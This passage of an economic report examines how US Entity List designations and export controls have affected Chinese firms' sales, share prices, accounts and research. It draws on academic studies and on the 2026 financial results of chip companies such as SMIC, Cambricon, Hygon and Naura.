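That small figure may understate the damage, because He and colleagues hold each firm's current sales growth constant. Sales growth makes up close to half of the index, so this adjustment may remove much of the effect they are trying to measure. Without any adjustments, the fall was 0.0699, about 16 times as large, but that figure also includes the effects of everything else that differed between the industries.

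*The Long- and Short-term Effects of Entity-list Sanctions on Chinese Firms* (Shao, Jiang and Chen, 2025) uses industry-level trade records from 2015 to 2023 and also finds that designations harmed key industries at first but that the harm later weakened. The designated firms could still have suffered a lasting loss, because an industry's exports can recover when other companies replace the ones that BIS named.

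Sister companies are a more serious problem for the MITRE estimate than rivals, because sales that move to a sister company look like lost sales. Listing a company does not automatically cover its parent, subsidiaries or sister companies. BIS warns that using one of them as a front may break the law, but a separate company trading on its own account could still buy American goods.

Large groups have many such companies. The Wire China reported that 131 Huawei subsidiaries were still outside the Entity List's restrictions in the summer of 2025. The Affiliates Rule would reach many such companies, but it came too late to affect accounts that end in 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) explains that BIS issued the rule on 29 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November. Accounts for whole business groups would show whether sales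 had disappeared or moved to other companies in the group.

The estimate also covers only designation, not item controls such as those of October 2022.

### Firms on the stock exchange

In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) use the accounts of manufacturing and information technology firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022. They match designated firms with others that had similar sales per worker, capital per worker, state ownership and subsidies the year before. Income did not change in the year of designation. A year later it was about 8% lower than the comparison group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 18% to a gain of 4%, so a first-year loss of 30%, as in the MITRE study, looks unlikely for these firms.

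Returns on assets and equity did not change significantly either. Total assets fell by 6% to 7%, but the fall disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator. But with that method, designated and comparison firms' assets were already on different trends before designation, so it remains unclear whether designation reduced assets.

The results may differ partly because Hayakawa and Yang treat every listed company in a designated firm's business group as designated. If a designated subsidiary passes its orders to a sister company, the MITRE study records a loss, but a study of the whole group may not. Grouping companies this way could also hide a real loss by mixing designated firms with sister companies that can still buy American goods freely. Listed companies are usually larger than the firms in the MITRE sample and may find other suppliers more easily. Hayakawa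 and Yang also follow companies for only one year after the year of designation, so their study could miss later damage.

Government subsidies may have reduced the harm to listed firms. Hayakawa and Yang report that subsidies rose by about 23% after designation, though converting their log coefficients to percentages gives 25% to 29%. The increase came in the first year and was no longer significant in the second. It was concentrated among firms for which officials normally refuse licences. Firms for which officials decide licences case by case had no significant increase in subsidies, but their inventories grew by about 15%, perhaps because they expected stricter rules. This group provides only a few dozen observations.

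Li also finds no loss of profit among listed designated firms. But profit is one of the easier accounting figures to manipulate, and designation may give managers a reason to do so. *Export control and earnings management* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that designated firms use more accounting discretion to improve their reported results, for example by recording income early. This is more common where oversight by auditors, investors or boards is weak. Firms that do it more after designation later have lower profitability and slower sales growth.

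Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's *Dr Suyi Liu Reveals Impact of Export Controls on Corporate Accounting Behaviour* (2025) reports that, in data for 2014 to 2023, designated firms had a 3.5% higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms, 0.4% more volatile cash flow and about a 5.1% higher probability of weak internal controls. Their discretionary accruals, the part of reported earnings that cash receipts and normal business conditions don't explain, were 1.5% higher.

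That 1.5% could be a large part of a firm's profit if Huang and colleagues measure accruals as a share of total assets, as accounting researchers usually do. The average designated firm in the MITRE sample had assets of 1,166 million yuan and a pre-tax profit of 45 million, so accruals worth 1.5% of assets would add 17 million yuan, more than a third of that profit. Stable reported profits are therefore weak evidence that designation did no harm. The higher bankruptcy risk also casts doubt on the idea that designated firms shrink but stay safe.

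### What happened to sanctioned Russian firms

The results of Western sanctions on Russian companies vary even more. Ahn and Ludema (2020), in *The sword and the shield*, find that firms sanctioned by the United States and the European Union from 2014 lost revenue, assets and employees compared with similar firms. The losses were larger in industries that relied on Western services. Strategic firms did better than other sanctioned firms, which Ahn and Ludema take as a sign that the Russian state shielded them at its own expense.

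Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, finds the opposite average effect. In data on more than 600,000 Russian firms, sanctioned ones ended up with 38% more capital relative to the rest. In the paper's 2022 version, the gains were 35% in capital and 21% in revenue. Both private and state-owned targets received more government contracts and credit, and the state-owned ones also received more subsidies. Most of these firms already had more capital than they could use efficiently, so protecting them lowered the productivity of the whole economy by up to 1%.

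Nigmatulina attributes the disagreement partly to the samples. Ahn and Ludema include foreign companies that the Russian state could do little to help, owned by Russians whose assets Western governments had frozen. Nigmatulina looks only at firms based in Russia and follows them through several waves of sanctions. *The Impact of Foreign Sanctions on Firm Performance in Russia*, by Huynh, Hoang and Ongena, finds no effect on energy firms but harm in other sectors, including lower investment. However, it measures how many sanctions were in force, so its result combines the effects on sanctioned and unsanctioned companies.

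The sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were closer to item controls. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, report that Western countries banned exports that had made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports before the war. Imports of the banned products from those countries fell by 55%. That figure measures the drop in imports from those countries, but a firm that found another supplier might have kept its sales.

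China also compensates designated firms, but the known subsidies are small compared with the losses in the MITRE study. Li estimates that each publicly traded designated firm received about $14.4 million in extra subsidies over three years, or roughly 34 million yuan a year. For the average firm in the MITRE study, a 44% shortfall from its revenue before designation is about 300 million yuan a year. The subsidies would replace about a tenth of that lost revenue, and probably less for the larger firms that Li studies. Government contracts may be worth more than the subsidies, but Li reports only the number of contracts.

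The 2014 sanctions mainly cut Russian companies off from Western finance, and a state bank can replace a foreign loan, but a subsidy can't immediately replace a chipmaking machine that no Chinese company knows how to build. Compensation should therefore work best for Chinese firms that can buy adequate substitutes. The faster fall in revenue among electronics and computer firms is consistent with this, as are the larger Russian losses in industries that depended on Western services.

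## What do the share prices and accounts of listed Chinese chip companies show?

Investors can react to a designation within minutes, while its effects may take years to reach a company's accounts. Share prices therefore give the earliest estimate of the damage, but they reflect expected profit, and a company can become more profitable while its chips get worse. Chinese manufacturers' shares fell after the early rounds of designations and reacted less to later ones. Several well-known designated chip companies now report fast-growing sales. Neither the share price movements nor the sales growth shows by itself whether the controls hurt these companies.

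### Measuring a share's reaction

Economists measure the reaction with an event study. They take a period well before the announcement, such as 100 trading days, and estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

predicted return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. The abnormal return for each day around the announcement is the share's actual return minus the predicted return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these over several days.

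Take an invented chipmaker with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. News of its designation comes out on day 0:

| Day | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.9% | −1.5% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.0% | −3.8% |
| 1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | −1.0% | −1.6% |
| 2 | −0.5% | −0.6% | +0.4% | +1.0% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −5.9% over the four days, or −4.4% counting from day 0. For a company worth 10 billion yuan, this means investors expected the designation to cost shareholders 590 million yuan if the fall on day −1 reflected a leak, or 440 million if it was a coincidence.

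A figure for one company is usually too noisy to be of much use. If a share typically moves by 3% a day for unrelated reasons, it will move by about 10% over 11 days. Averaging over 62 companies reduces that to 1.3%, but only if their shares move independently. Chip shares tend to rise and fall together, and an average correlation of just 0.02 raises the figure to 1.9%. Real share prices can move more than this. Naura, which makes chipmaking machines, lost 38% of its market value between 18 August and 30 October 2026, almost two years after its designation, according to Ifeng's *Naura Hits Its Daily Limit* (2026).

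### A loss that faded

Lü, Li and Ma (2024), in *Impacts of Entity List Events on Performance of High-end Manufacturing Enterprises in China*, examine seven rounds of designations between 2018 and 2021 that involved more than 96 manufacturers. The first rounds brought significant losses. Later ones did less damage, and investors bid shares up in response to some of them. The reaction spread to other companies in the same four industries. Firms coped better if they had stronger operating results, a more concentrated supply chain and a steadier record of innovation.

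Some Chinese companies probably learned to live with designation, but the losses could also have faded because investors saw it coming. Suppose designation always costs a company 10% of its value. If nobody expects it, the shares fall by 10% on the news. If investors already think it 60% likely, the shares have lost 6% beforehand and fall by only about 4% more. After BIS designated Huawei in May 2019, anyone who owned shares in another strategic Chinese technology company had good reason to worry that it would be designated too. If investors increasingly expected designations, event studies would show smaller and smaller losses even though each designation did as much harm as the last.

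Such expectations can't explain why some share prices rose, because a harmful event that investors partly expected should still lower the price a little. A rise means that investors thought the company would gain, that they had feared something worse, or that other news arrived on the same days. The companies also differed from round to round, and the later ones may have depended less on America.

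The spread to other companies also makes the loss harder to measure. If a designated firm's shares fall by 8% and an index of chip shares falls by 3% because investors expect more designations, subtracting the index leaves a loss of 5% instead of the full 8%. A broad market index would hide less of the loss. Researchers who use cnevent, a program for event studies of Chinese listed companies that Fang and Cao helped write, can choose the market index and the days to include. A result that appears with only one index or one set of days deserves little trust.

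### Gains among suppliers

In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary paper from Peking University, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) study Chinese companies that supply designated firms. They identify these suppliers from the top five suppliers and top five customers that Chinese listed companies disclose. For each of 62 suppliers, they use the earliest news report to date BIS's first designation of one of its customers. From five trading days before the news to five days after, the suppliers' shares gained an average of 3.48% more than a standard model predicted. The model adjusts for the market and for the usual differences in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

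They take this to mean that investors expected Chinese suppliers to replace American ones, whose own shares fell. The explanation is plausible, but the timing is awkward:

| Days counted | Average cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|
| −5 to +5 | 3.48% |
| −2 to +2 | 2.26% |
| 0 to +1 | −0.09% |
| 0 to +5 | 2.25% |

The Chinese suppliers gained nothing on the day of the news or the day after. From the day of the news through the fifth day after it, they gained 2.25%, which could easily be chance. They gained another 1.2 percentage points in the two days before the news, and the 11-day gain is statistically significant only if those two days are included.

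An early gain seems more likely to reflect luck or wrong dates for some of the Chinese news than a leak. A leak from Washington would probably reach investors in American suppliers at least as soon, and their shares barely moved before day 0 in the same study. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a New York Fed study of American suppliers, likewise finds no abnormal returns in the ten days before the announcements. A later poster by Liu, Ruan and Zheng labels the same 3.48% as covering ten days either side of the news, so one of the two labels is presumably a mistake.

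The suppliers' accounts give some support. Their return on assets, which is profit as a share of everything a company owns, rose by 0.9 percentage points after a customer's designation when the economists adjust for differences between firms. That would be a substantial gain, since other listed firms averaged a 5.8% return. Without the adjustments, the rise is 0.3 points and could be due to chance. The designated firms' own return on assets didn't change, which matches Hayakawa and Yang's finding.

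### Why shares can rise when a control works

Even if the suppliers' gain is real, it doesn't count against the controls, because their shares would also rise if the controls worked. A designated firm that could always have bought the Chinese part but chose the American one presumably thought the American one was better or cheaper. When it has to switch, the Chinese supplier gains an order and the designated firm gets a part it had chosen not to buy.

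A designated firm's own shares can also rise while its technology gets worse. Suppose a company earns 100 million yuan a year. Designation costs it 20 million in lost foreign sales and 15 million in more expensive parts. But it gains 45 million from government subsidies, orders that the government tells state-owned companies to place, and American rules that keep its strongest foreign rival out of China. Its profit rises to 110 million, and its shares may well go up by 10%. Yet its chips are slower than before, its customers pay more for them, and taxpayers fund the subsidies.

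A fall in share prices is just as ambiguous, since investors may be reacting to the loss of wary foreign customers rather than to a worse product.

Chinese trading rules can also delay the full change in a share price. Shares on the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen can move by at most 10% a day, and those on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies by 20%. If a designation makes a main-board company worth 25% less, its shares might fall from 100 yuan to 90, then to 81, and reach 75 only on the third day. A study that stops after two days would record a loss of 19%. Naura's shares rose by the full 10% on 4 November 2026, with no company announcement to explain it, so buyers may have been willing to pay more than the closing price. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also trades in Hong Kong, which has no such daily limit, so researchers can compare its two prices.

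State buying may also hide a loss. Chinese state funds sometimes buy shares to stop a market fall, often through funds that track an index. If this lifts every share equally, the market return rises too, and subtracting it removes the effect. If the state funds buy index funds that hold mostly technology companies, a designated chipmaker's shares rise by more than the market, and the difference looks like good news about the company. Money flowing into ordinary index funds has the same effect. The China Securities Journal's *Leading Chinese AI Chip Company's Profit Up 147%* (2026) reports that three index funds increased their holdings of the AI chip designer Cambricon in the third quarter of 2026. Such funds buy whatever their index contains, so the purchases aren't evidence of how anyone judged Cambricon's prospects.

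Researchers can also miss the reaction by looking at the wrong days. The official notices give only the date a designation takes effect, and Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that press reports came between 1 and 13 days earlier. A study covering the five days on either side of the official date would sometimes begin after investors had finished reacting.

Most targets have no share price. Liu, Ruan and Zheng identified 670 Chinese companies and research institutions that BIS had designated by the end of 2023, and only 46 of them were trading in Shanghai or Shenzhen when they were designated. Hygon, which designs server processors and AI chips, was designated in June 2019 but did not list its shares until 2022.

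### Four companies' accounts

Accounts avoid some of these problems because they record what companies sold and spent. The table below covers SMIC, Cambricon, Hygon and Naura, with amounts in billions of yuan. For 2026, revenue, research spending and grants come from Cambricon's *Third-Quarter Report* (2026) and Hygon's *Third-Quarter Report* (2026) for those two companies. SMIC's revenue comes from *SMIC Publishes Its Latest Quarterly Results* (Wen, 2026), and Naura's figures come from Ifeng. Most of the 2025 revenue figures are calculated from the growth rates that the companies reported.

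| | SMIC | Cambricon | Hygon | Naura |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated | Dec 2020 | Dec 2022 | June 2019 | Dec 2024 |
| Revenue, last full year before designation | 22.0 (2019) | 0.72 (2021) | 0.05 (2018) | 22.1 (2023) |
| Revenue, Jan–Sept 2025 | 49.5 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 27.3 |
| Revenue, Jan–Sept 2026 | 60.6 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| Gross margin | 29.9% (Q3) | 56.5% (Q3) | 58.7% (Q3) | 39.4% (Jan–Sept) |
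| Research spending, Jan–Sept 2026 | – | 1.2 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| One-off government grants, Jan–Sept 2026 | – | 0.12 | 0.27 | – |
| Inventories, end of 2025 | – | 4.9 | 6.4 | 28.6 |
| Inventories, end of Sept 2026 | – | 11.7 | 8.9 | 33.9 |

All four companies now sell more in nine months than they did in the last full year before designation. The MITRE study, by contrast, found losses on average. These four were chosen for their prominence and are among China's most successful chip companies, so they were more likely to show growth.

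The starting points also differ. Hygon had barely begun selling chips in 2018, so its growth since then shows little except that it survived. Cambricon's revenue was 721 million yuan in 2021 and 709 million in 2023, the first full year after its designation. From those figures, the company seemed to have stopped growing, but three years later its sales were doubling annually and the designation looked harmless.

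Naura's record looks worse. Ifeng's *Naura's Net Profit Reaches 5.392 Billion Yuan* (2026) puts its profit at 2.35 billion yuan in 2022, 3.90 billion in 2023, 5.62 billion in 2024 and 5.52 billion in 2025. Profit grew by 44% in 2024, the year that ended with Naura's designation, and fell by 2% in 2025. If it had grown by 44% again, it would have reached 8.1 billion yuan, so one could claim that designation reduced Naura's 2025 profit by about a third.

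That claim would be rash. Naura earned 5.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025 but only 0.4 billion in the last three months. With an average fourth quarter, its profit would have grown by about 22% that year. One bad quarter could have many causes, and few companies grow by 44% year after year.

Makers of chipmaking machines also record revenue long after they take an order. Yicai's *Third-Quarter Reports of Semiconductor Equipment Companies* (2026) reports that the equipment maker Piotech usually takes three to six months to deliver an order, and that customers then typically test a machine for 3 to 24 months before the maker can record the sale. Some of Naura's 2026 revenue may therefore come from orders it took before its designation. Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024) reports that several companies in the chip supply chain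 expected the December 2024 controls to have only a limited effect on their operations. These companies had a reason to reassure customers and shareholders, and their accounts for the next year could not have shown that they were wrong.

Huawei publishes annual accounts even though outsiders can't buy its shares. It reported revenue of 721 billion yuan in 2018, 859 billion in 2019 and 891 billion in 2020, so sales kept growing for more than a year after the United States added it to the Entity List. Revenue fell by 29% to 637 billion in 2021, then recovered to 862 billion in 2024. By 2021 the United States had used the foreign direct product rule to cut off the chips that factories in Taiwan made for Huawei, and Huawei had sold its Honor phone business, so Honor's sales no longer counted. Looking only at the first 18 months would therefore make the Entity List seem useless, and looking only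 at 2021 would wrongly attribute to it the effects of the foreign direct product rule and the Honor sale.

### Where did the growth come from?

An invented example shows how one could divide a company's growth by cause. Chinese customers buy 100 billion yuan of AI chips one year and 150 billion the next. Foreign suppliers' share of these sales falls from 70% to 40%, while one Chinese company's share rises from 10% to 25%. The Chinese company's sales therefore grow from 10 billion yuan to 37.5 billion, an increase of 27.5 billion.

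- Market growth brings in 5 billion, since the company would have had 10% of the extra 50 billion anyway.
- The foreign suppliers' retreat brings in 15 billion. The company began with a third of all sales by Chinese suppliers. If it had only kept that third, its share of the whole market would have risen from 10% to 20%, and the extra 10% of 150 billion is 15 billion.
- Taking customers from other Chinese suppliers brings in the remaining 7.5 billion.

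Doing the steps in a different order changes the amounts somewhat. More importantly, state support doesn't appear as a separate item because it can affect all three. If state support leads a state-owned phone company to build an extra data centre, its chip order counts as market growth. If Beijing tells the company to stop buying Nvidia chips, the order that replaces them counts as foreign retreat. If a subsidy lets the chipmaker undercut a local rival, the sale counts as a win over that rival. American controls also don't account for all of the foreign retreat, because China restricts imports of these chips too.

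Sales by region and product are the best place to start. SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, 34% more than a year earlier. Cfi's *SMIC's Third Quarter Beats Expectations* (2026) reports that SMIC's sales in China rose 41% to $2.90 billion. Sales elsewhere must therefore have fallen by about 11%, so all the growth came from China.

SMIC's factories were nearly full, so this does not necessarily mean that nervous foreign customers left. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand grew faster. American customers, who are still allowed to buy from SMIC, provided 7.8% of its revenue.

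Much of SMIC's growth can't have come from customers who had lost access to foreign chips. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the unexpectedly strong quarter to chips that AI equipment needs alongside its main processors, such as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. SMIC makes many of these with older technology, and Chinese customers could usually buy similar ones abroad. Some may have moved their orders to SMIC in case Washington restricts those chips next, but the accounts would not separate those orders from orders by customers who needed more chips.

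Diverted demand is a more natural explanation for AI chips, whose foreign suppliers do face restrictions. *Hygon's Results Grow Steadily* (Ren, 2026), a self-published column, cites estimates from the research firm IDC that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 and that Huawei had 28%. Huawei is unlisted, so studies of listed companies may leave out the company that gained most from Nvidia's decline.

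The market clearly grew a lot as well. Cambricon's revenue rose by 107% in the first nine months of 2026, and MetaX, a smaller AI chip designer, expected its own to rise by between 106% and 151%, according to the China Securities Journal. Growth this large at both companies can't have come mainly from taking each other's customers. But their sales figures don't show how much of the new business would otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

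A company whose strongest competitor can't sell in China should be able to charge more, which might show up in its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. Cfi's *Cambricon's Gross Margin Rises* (2026) gives a third-quarter margin of 57% for Cambricon, and its *Hygon's Profits and Stocks Both Rise* (2026) gives 59% for Hygon. Both margins were higher than in the previous quarter, which is consistent with reduced competition but also with a switch to newer, more profitable products.

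SMIC's margin rose from 22.0% to 29.9% in a year, partly because it divided the fixed cost of its factories among more chips. Ifeng's *How Good Were SMIC's Third-Quarter Results?* (2026) calculates that depreciation, the cost of factories and machines spread over their useful lives, made up 42% of SMIC's cost of sales. SMIC bears that cost whether its machines are busy or idle, and its factories were 97% full. It also earned about 11% more per wafer, the disc on which it makes chips, though a change in the mix of products accounts for some of that increase.

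Naura's margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4%. The company blamed bulk discounts and the cost of changing parts in new products. A company with a captive market shouldn't need to offer many discounts, so Naura may be facing serious competition from other Chinese equipment makers.

### Subsidies and stockpiles

The grants visible in the companies' accounts are small relative to their profits. In the first nine months of 2026, Cambricon recorded 123 million yuan of one-off grants, or 3% of its profit before tax, and Hygon recorded 269 million, or 7%.

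These lines leave out regular grants that a company receives under fixed rules, and they don't show low-interest loans or orders from state-owned customers. Companies may also get help through the tax system. Cambricon's profit was about 3.71 billion yuan both before and after tax, perhaps because of past losses or tax breaks for chip designers. Ownership may matter too. Zhang (2026) reports in *Hygon's Third-Quarter Revenue Up 45.46%* that two investment groups from the city of Chengdu together own 13% of Hygon. Hygon attributes its growth to AI and to customers now choosing Chinese chips because of market demand rather than government policy. Revenue figures can't confirm that, because they don't separate sales to customers who wanted the chips from sales to customers who were told to buy them.

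Inventories are the clearest sign that these companies worry about supply. Cambricon's inventory more than doubled in nine months. At third-quarter rates of use, it held enough stock for almost two years of sales, while Hygon held enough for about 11 months. Cambricon had also paid suppliers 3.0 billion yuan in advance, up from 0.7 billion at the start of the year.

Stockpiling has cost Cambricon money. Ifeng's *What Is Going On at Cambricon?* (2026) reports that the company wrote off 502 million yuan in the first nine months, up from 87 million a year earlier, mostly because its inventory had lost value. Cambricon said it had bought raw materials as a strategic reserve and that they were getting old. The write-off equals about 14% of its profit before tax and is four times its one-off grants. If fear of American controls caused the stockpiling, the controls did damage that would not appear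 in sales figures.

But Cambricon may have stockpiled for other reasons. Memory chips were scarce in 2026, and the brokerage Shanxi Securities thought Cambricon was paying early to secure supplies. A company whose sales are doubling needs larger inventories anyway. Naura's inventories are even harder to interpret, because equipment makers' inventories often include delivered machines that customers are still testing.

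Profit is the least helpful figure in the accounts for measuring the effect of a designation, because it can partly reflect movements in the Chinese stock market. SMIC's operating profit rose by 33% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the profit belonging to its shareholders fell by 11%, mainly because investment funds that it partly owns had lost value. The equipment maker ACM Shanghai also gave investments as the main reason its third-quarter profit fell by 86% from a year earlier.

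### The missing comparison group

These accounts don't show what the four companies would have sold without the controls, and adding more years or lines to the table wouldn't change that. Cambricon might have grown more slowly if Nvidia had been free to sell in China, or faster if it had been able to have its chips made in Taiwan. SMIC might have sold more advanced chips with better machines, or lost customers to foreign factories.

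The equipment makers show how hard it would be to find a comparison. Naura's revenue grew by about 25% in the first half of 2026, close to the 23% rise in worldwide equipment shipments that Yicai reports for the second quarter. Naura's growth dropped to 1.3% in the third quarter. National Business Daily's *Naura: Third-Quarter Net Profit Up 5%* (2026) says that a shortage of materials had delayed some deliveries, but Naura did not say which materials were scarce or why. Piotech, which BIS designated in the same round, grew by only 1.8%.

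The slowdown at both designated companies could be a delayed effect of designation. Brokers at Everbright Securities instead attributed Piotech's slowdown to an unusually strong quarter the year before and to which machines customers had accepted. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison with undesignated Chinese companies that make similar machines from similar American parts and had orders at a similar stage.

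## Do the controls make Chinese firms do more research, or better research?

A 2007 US rule restricting certain types of goods probably led the Chinese firms that had imported them to file more patents, and perhaps to spend more on research. The Entity List doesn't seem to have had the same effect. The more careful studies find no rise in listed firms' research spending over the first two years, and a fall of about a tenth in their patents. Several other studies find large increases, but they compare listed firms with quite different companies, or use measures that can rise without any improvement in research.

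### Two opposite pressures

Suppose a company buys an American part for a product that will earn it 100 million yuan. It could develop its own part for 50 million, but it has no reason to. If an export control then cuts off the American part, the product will earn nothing unless the company develops its own. That part wouldn't be quite as good, so the product would earn 80 million, which is still enough to make spending the 50 million worthwhile.

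But the control may also take away what the company needs for its research. If it loses its American design software and test equipment, developing the part might cost 90 million, which is more than the part would earn. Even if the part cost only 50 million to develop, a company that has lost half its sales may not have the money. Its engineers may also lose the chance to learn from imported machines and foreign colleagues. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that imported technology usually complements Chinese firms' own research rather than replacing it.

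Sometimes neither pressure is strong. A firm with a large stockpile, an indirect supplier or a generous subsidy can continue the research it had already planned.

### Importers after the 2007 rule

Liu and colleagues did the best-designed study, on the "China Military Catch-All Rule" that BIS issued in June 2007. Exporters needed a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. Civilian buyers could in principle still get them, but many American exporters, especially small ones, couldn't tell which Chinese companies had military ties and avoided sales that might bring a penalty.

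BIS's first draft covered goods in 77 customs categories. After public comments and a government review of each item's military uses, American sales and availability elsewhere, BIS dropped 18 categories and kept 59. Liu and colleagues compare firms that had imported goods in any of the 59 categories before 2007 with firms that had imported goods in the dropped categories but none in the 59. Both groups bought foreign goods that BIS had considered restricting, so they should be more alike than importers and ordinary manufacturers would be. The study follows about 10,400 firms until 2013.

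| Outcome | Share of firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share (percentage points) | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods imported from the US | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Restricted goods imported from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patents related to the restricted goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
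| Other patents | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | 14% | +2.3 | +30.4% |

The fall in imports is probably exaggerated. A factory that bought one foreign lathe in 2004 and didn't need another for 15 years counts as a restricted firm whose imports fell to zero. The comparison firms, by definition, had imported none of the restricted goods before 2007, so their imports of those goods could only rise. The calculation would therefore show some fall from 2007 even if BIS had never issued the rule. Liu and colleagues also compare the restricted and dropped products directly, which avoids this problem. Imports of the restricted products still fell, but the estimates are much less certain because there are only 77 categories.

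The research and patent results don't have this flaw, because nobody sorted the firms by their research. But the percentage rise in patents depends on how many a firm already files. The 41% rise applies to a firm that files about a quarter of a patent a year, the average on the study's transformed scale, and amounts to one extra patent a year for every ten firms. For a firm that already files dozens, the same estimate implies a rise of about 10%.

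The 49% rise in research spending depends on the unit of measurement because it was estimated using the inverse hyperbolic sine of spending. The survey appears to record amounts in thousands of yuan. With amounts in single yuan, the same data and method would have given a rise of about 90%. The result is therefore better evidence that spending rose than of how much it rose.

Differences between industries could also explain part of the rise. The restricted categories include computers, telephone equipment and machine tools, while the dropped categories include textile machinery, laboratory reagents and many measuring instruments. Patenting may have been growing faster among electronics companies anyway. The main calculation adjusts for each firm's county and its earlier growth and patenting, but not for its industry.

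Liu and colleagues deal with this by matching restricted firms to others similar in industry, size, growth and research. Patents still rise, by roughly 48% using the study's own conversion method. Research spending rises by only about 10%, with a margin of error from a fall of 21% to a rise of 53%. Another check compares the restricted firms with a weighted mix of firms that had followed a similar path before the restrictions. In that check, research spending rises significantly but total patents do not. The increase in patents related to the restricted goods is the most consistent result across the checks.

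The firms also filed more applications that the Chinese patent office later granted, so the increase wasn't only in applications too weak to pass examination. Private firms account for most of the response, but the sample has too few state-owned firms to say much about them. Firms that had never exported spent more on research but did not patent more, perhaps because they were catching up with what others already knew.

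### Their Chinese suppliers

In the study, Chinese companies that made the restricted kinds of goods and sold to the affected importers had a 361% rise in patents related to those goods. They had very few such patents to begin with, so this amounts to about seven extra patents a year for every 100 suppliers. Their research spending and total patents did not change significantly.

This result is weaker than it looks because the sample over-represents companies that succeeded. Liu and colleagues identify suppliers from tax invoices, which begin in 2014. A company that tried to develop a substitute in 2008 and failed would probably not have been selling it in 2014.

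The choice of outcome also biases the comparison. The affected suppliers made restricted goods, such as machine tools, so patents in their own field count as "related". The comparison suppliers made goods from the dropped categories, so patents in their field count as "other". Chinese patenting grew enormously in these years, so related patents would have grown faster among the affected suppliers even without the rule. A fairer test would count each supplier's patents in its own products. The same problem affects the importers, though less severely, since most did not make the goods they imported.

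### Would advanced chips be different?

A Harvard Business School article by Blanding and Wen (2026), *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, presents the 2007 findings as a warning that today's controls may backfire. Wen co-authored the study behind those findings. The study itself leaves open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

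Chip companies are likely to respond less strongly, for two reasons. The 2007 rule reduced the affected firms' sales by only about 3%, compared with the 44% or more that Albertson and colleagues find for designated firms, and a company that has lost 3% of its sales can still pay for new research. The goods covered by the 2007 rule, which included ball bearings, lathes and hydraulic fluid as well as jet engines, were also easier to replace. A Chinese manufacturer could work on a better lathe with the tools it had, but a company trying to make the most advanced chips needs machines that are themselves under export control.

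But Chinese companies have far more engineers and research money than in 2007. Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patent applications a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, according to *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024). The study also finds that designation harms patenting less in industries where China is already close to the United States. If that applies to item controls too, a control on a mature chip that Chinese firms can nearly make should encourage more research than one on equipment they are many years from making.

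### What happened after designation

For designated firms, the results range from a fall in patents to a near doubling. Cao and colleagues found 182 designated firms in PATSTAT, a worldwide patent database, and studied those that BIS added between 2013 and 2019. Hayakawa and Yang examine research spending, and the published version of their study, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reaches the same conclusion as the draft. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) also use listed firms but find increases.

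Two Chinese-language studies find that the controls harmed innovation at first. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List Sanctions on Independent Innovation* (Li, Li and Li, 2024) covers computer and communications companies. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang, 2022) mainly covers publicly listed firms that imported the same American products as firms BIS had designated, whether or not they were designated themselves. All six studies use difference-in-differences.

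| Study | Firms affected | Years | Comparison firms | Research spending | Patents or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Designated firms that patent regularly | 2006–2021 | Same sector, similar patent record | – | Down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for citations |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Designated listed firms in manufacturing and IT | 2015–2022 | Similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No significant change | – |
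| Hu and colleagues | Designated listed manufacturers | 2013–2022 | Undesignated firms, not matched | Research intensity up 16.58% | Little or no change |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 designated listed firms | 2017–2022 | Nearly all other non-financial listed firms, not matched | Share of revenue up | Up 66% as reported, or 94% if converted from logs |
| Yu and colleagues | Listed firms importing the same products as designated firms | 2010–2017 | Other listed firms | Down 11% at first, up 10% after three years | Invention patents down 27% after a year, no clear effect after three |
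| Li, Li and Li | Computer and communications firms | 2013–2021 | Other firms in these industries | – | Down at first, then recovering |

### Similar firms, different answers

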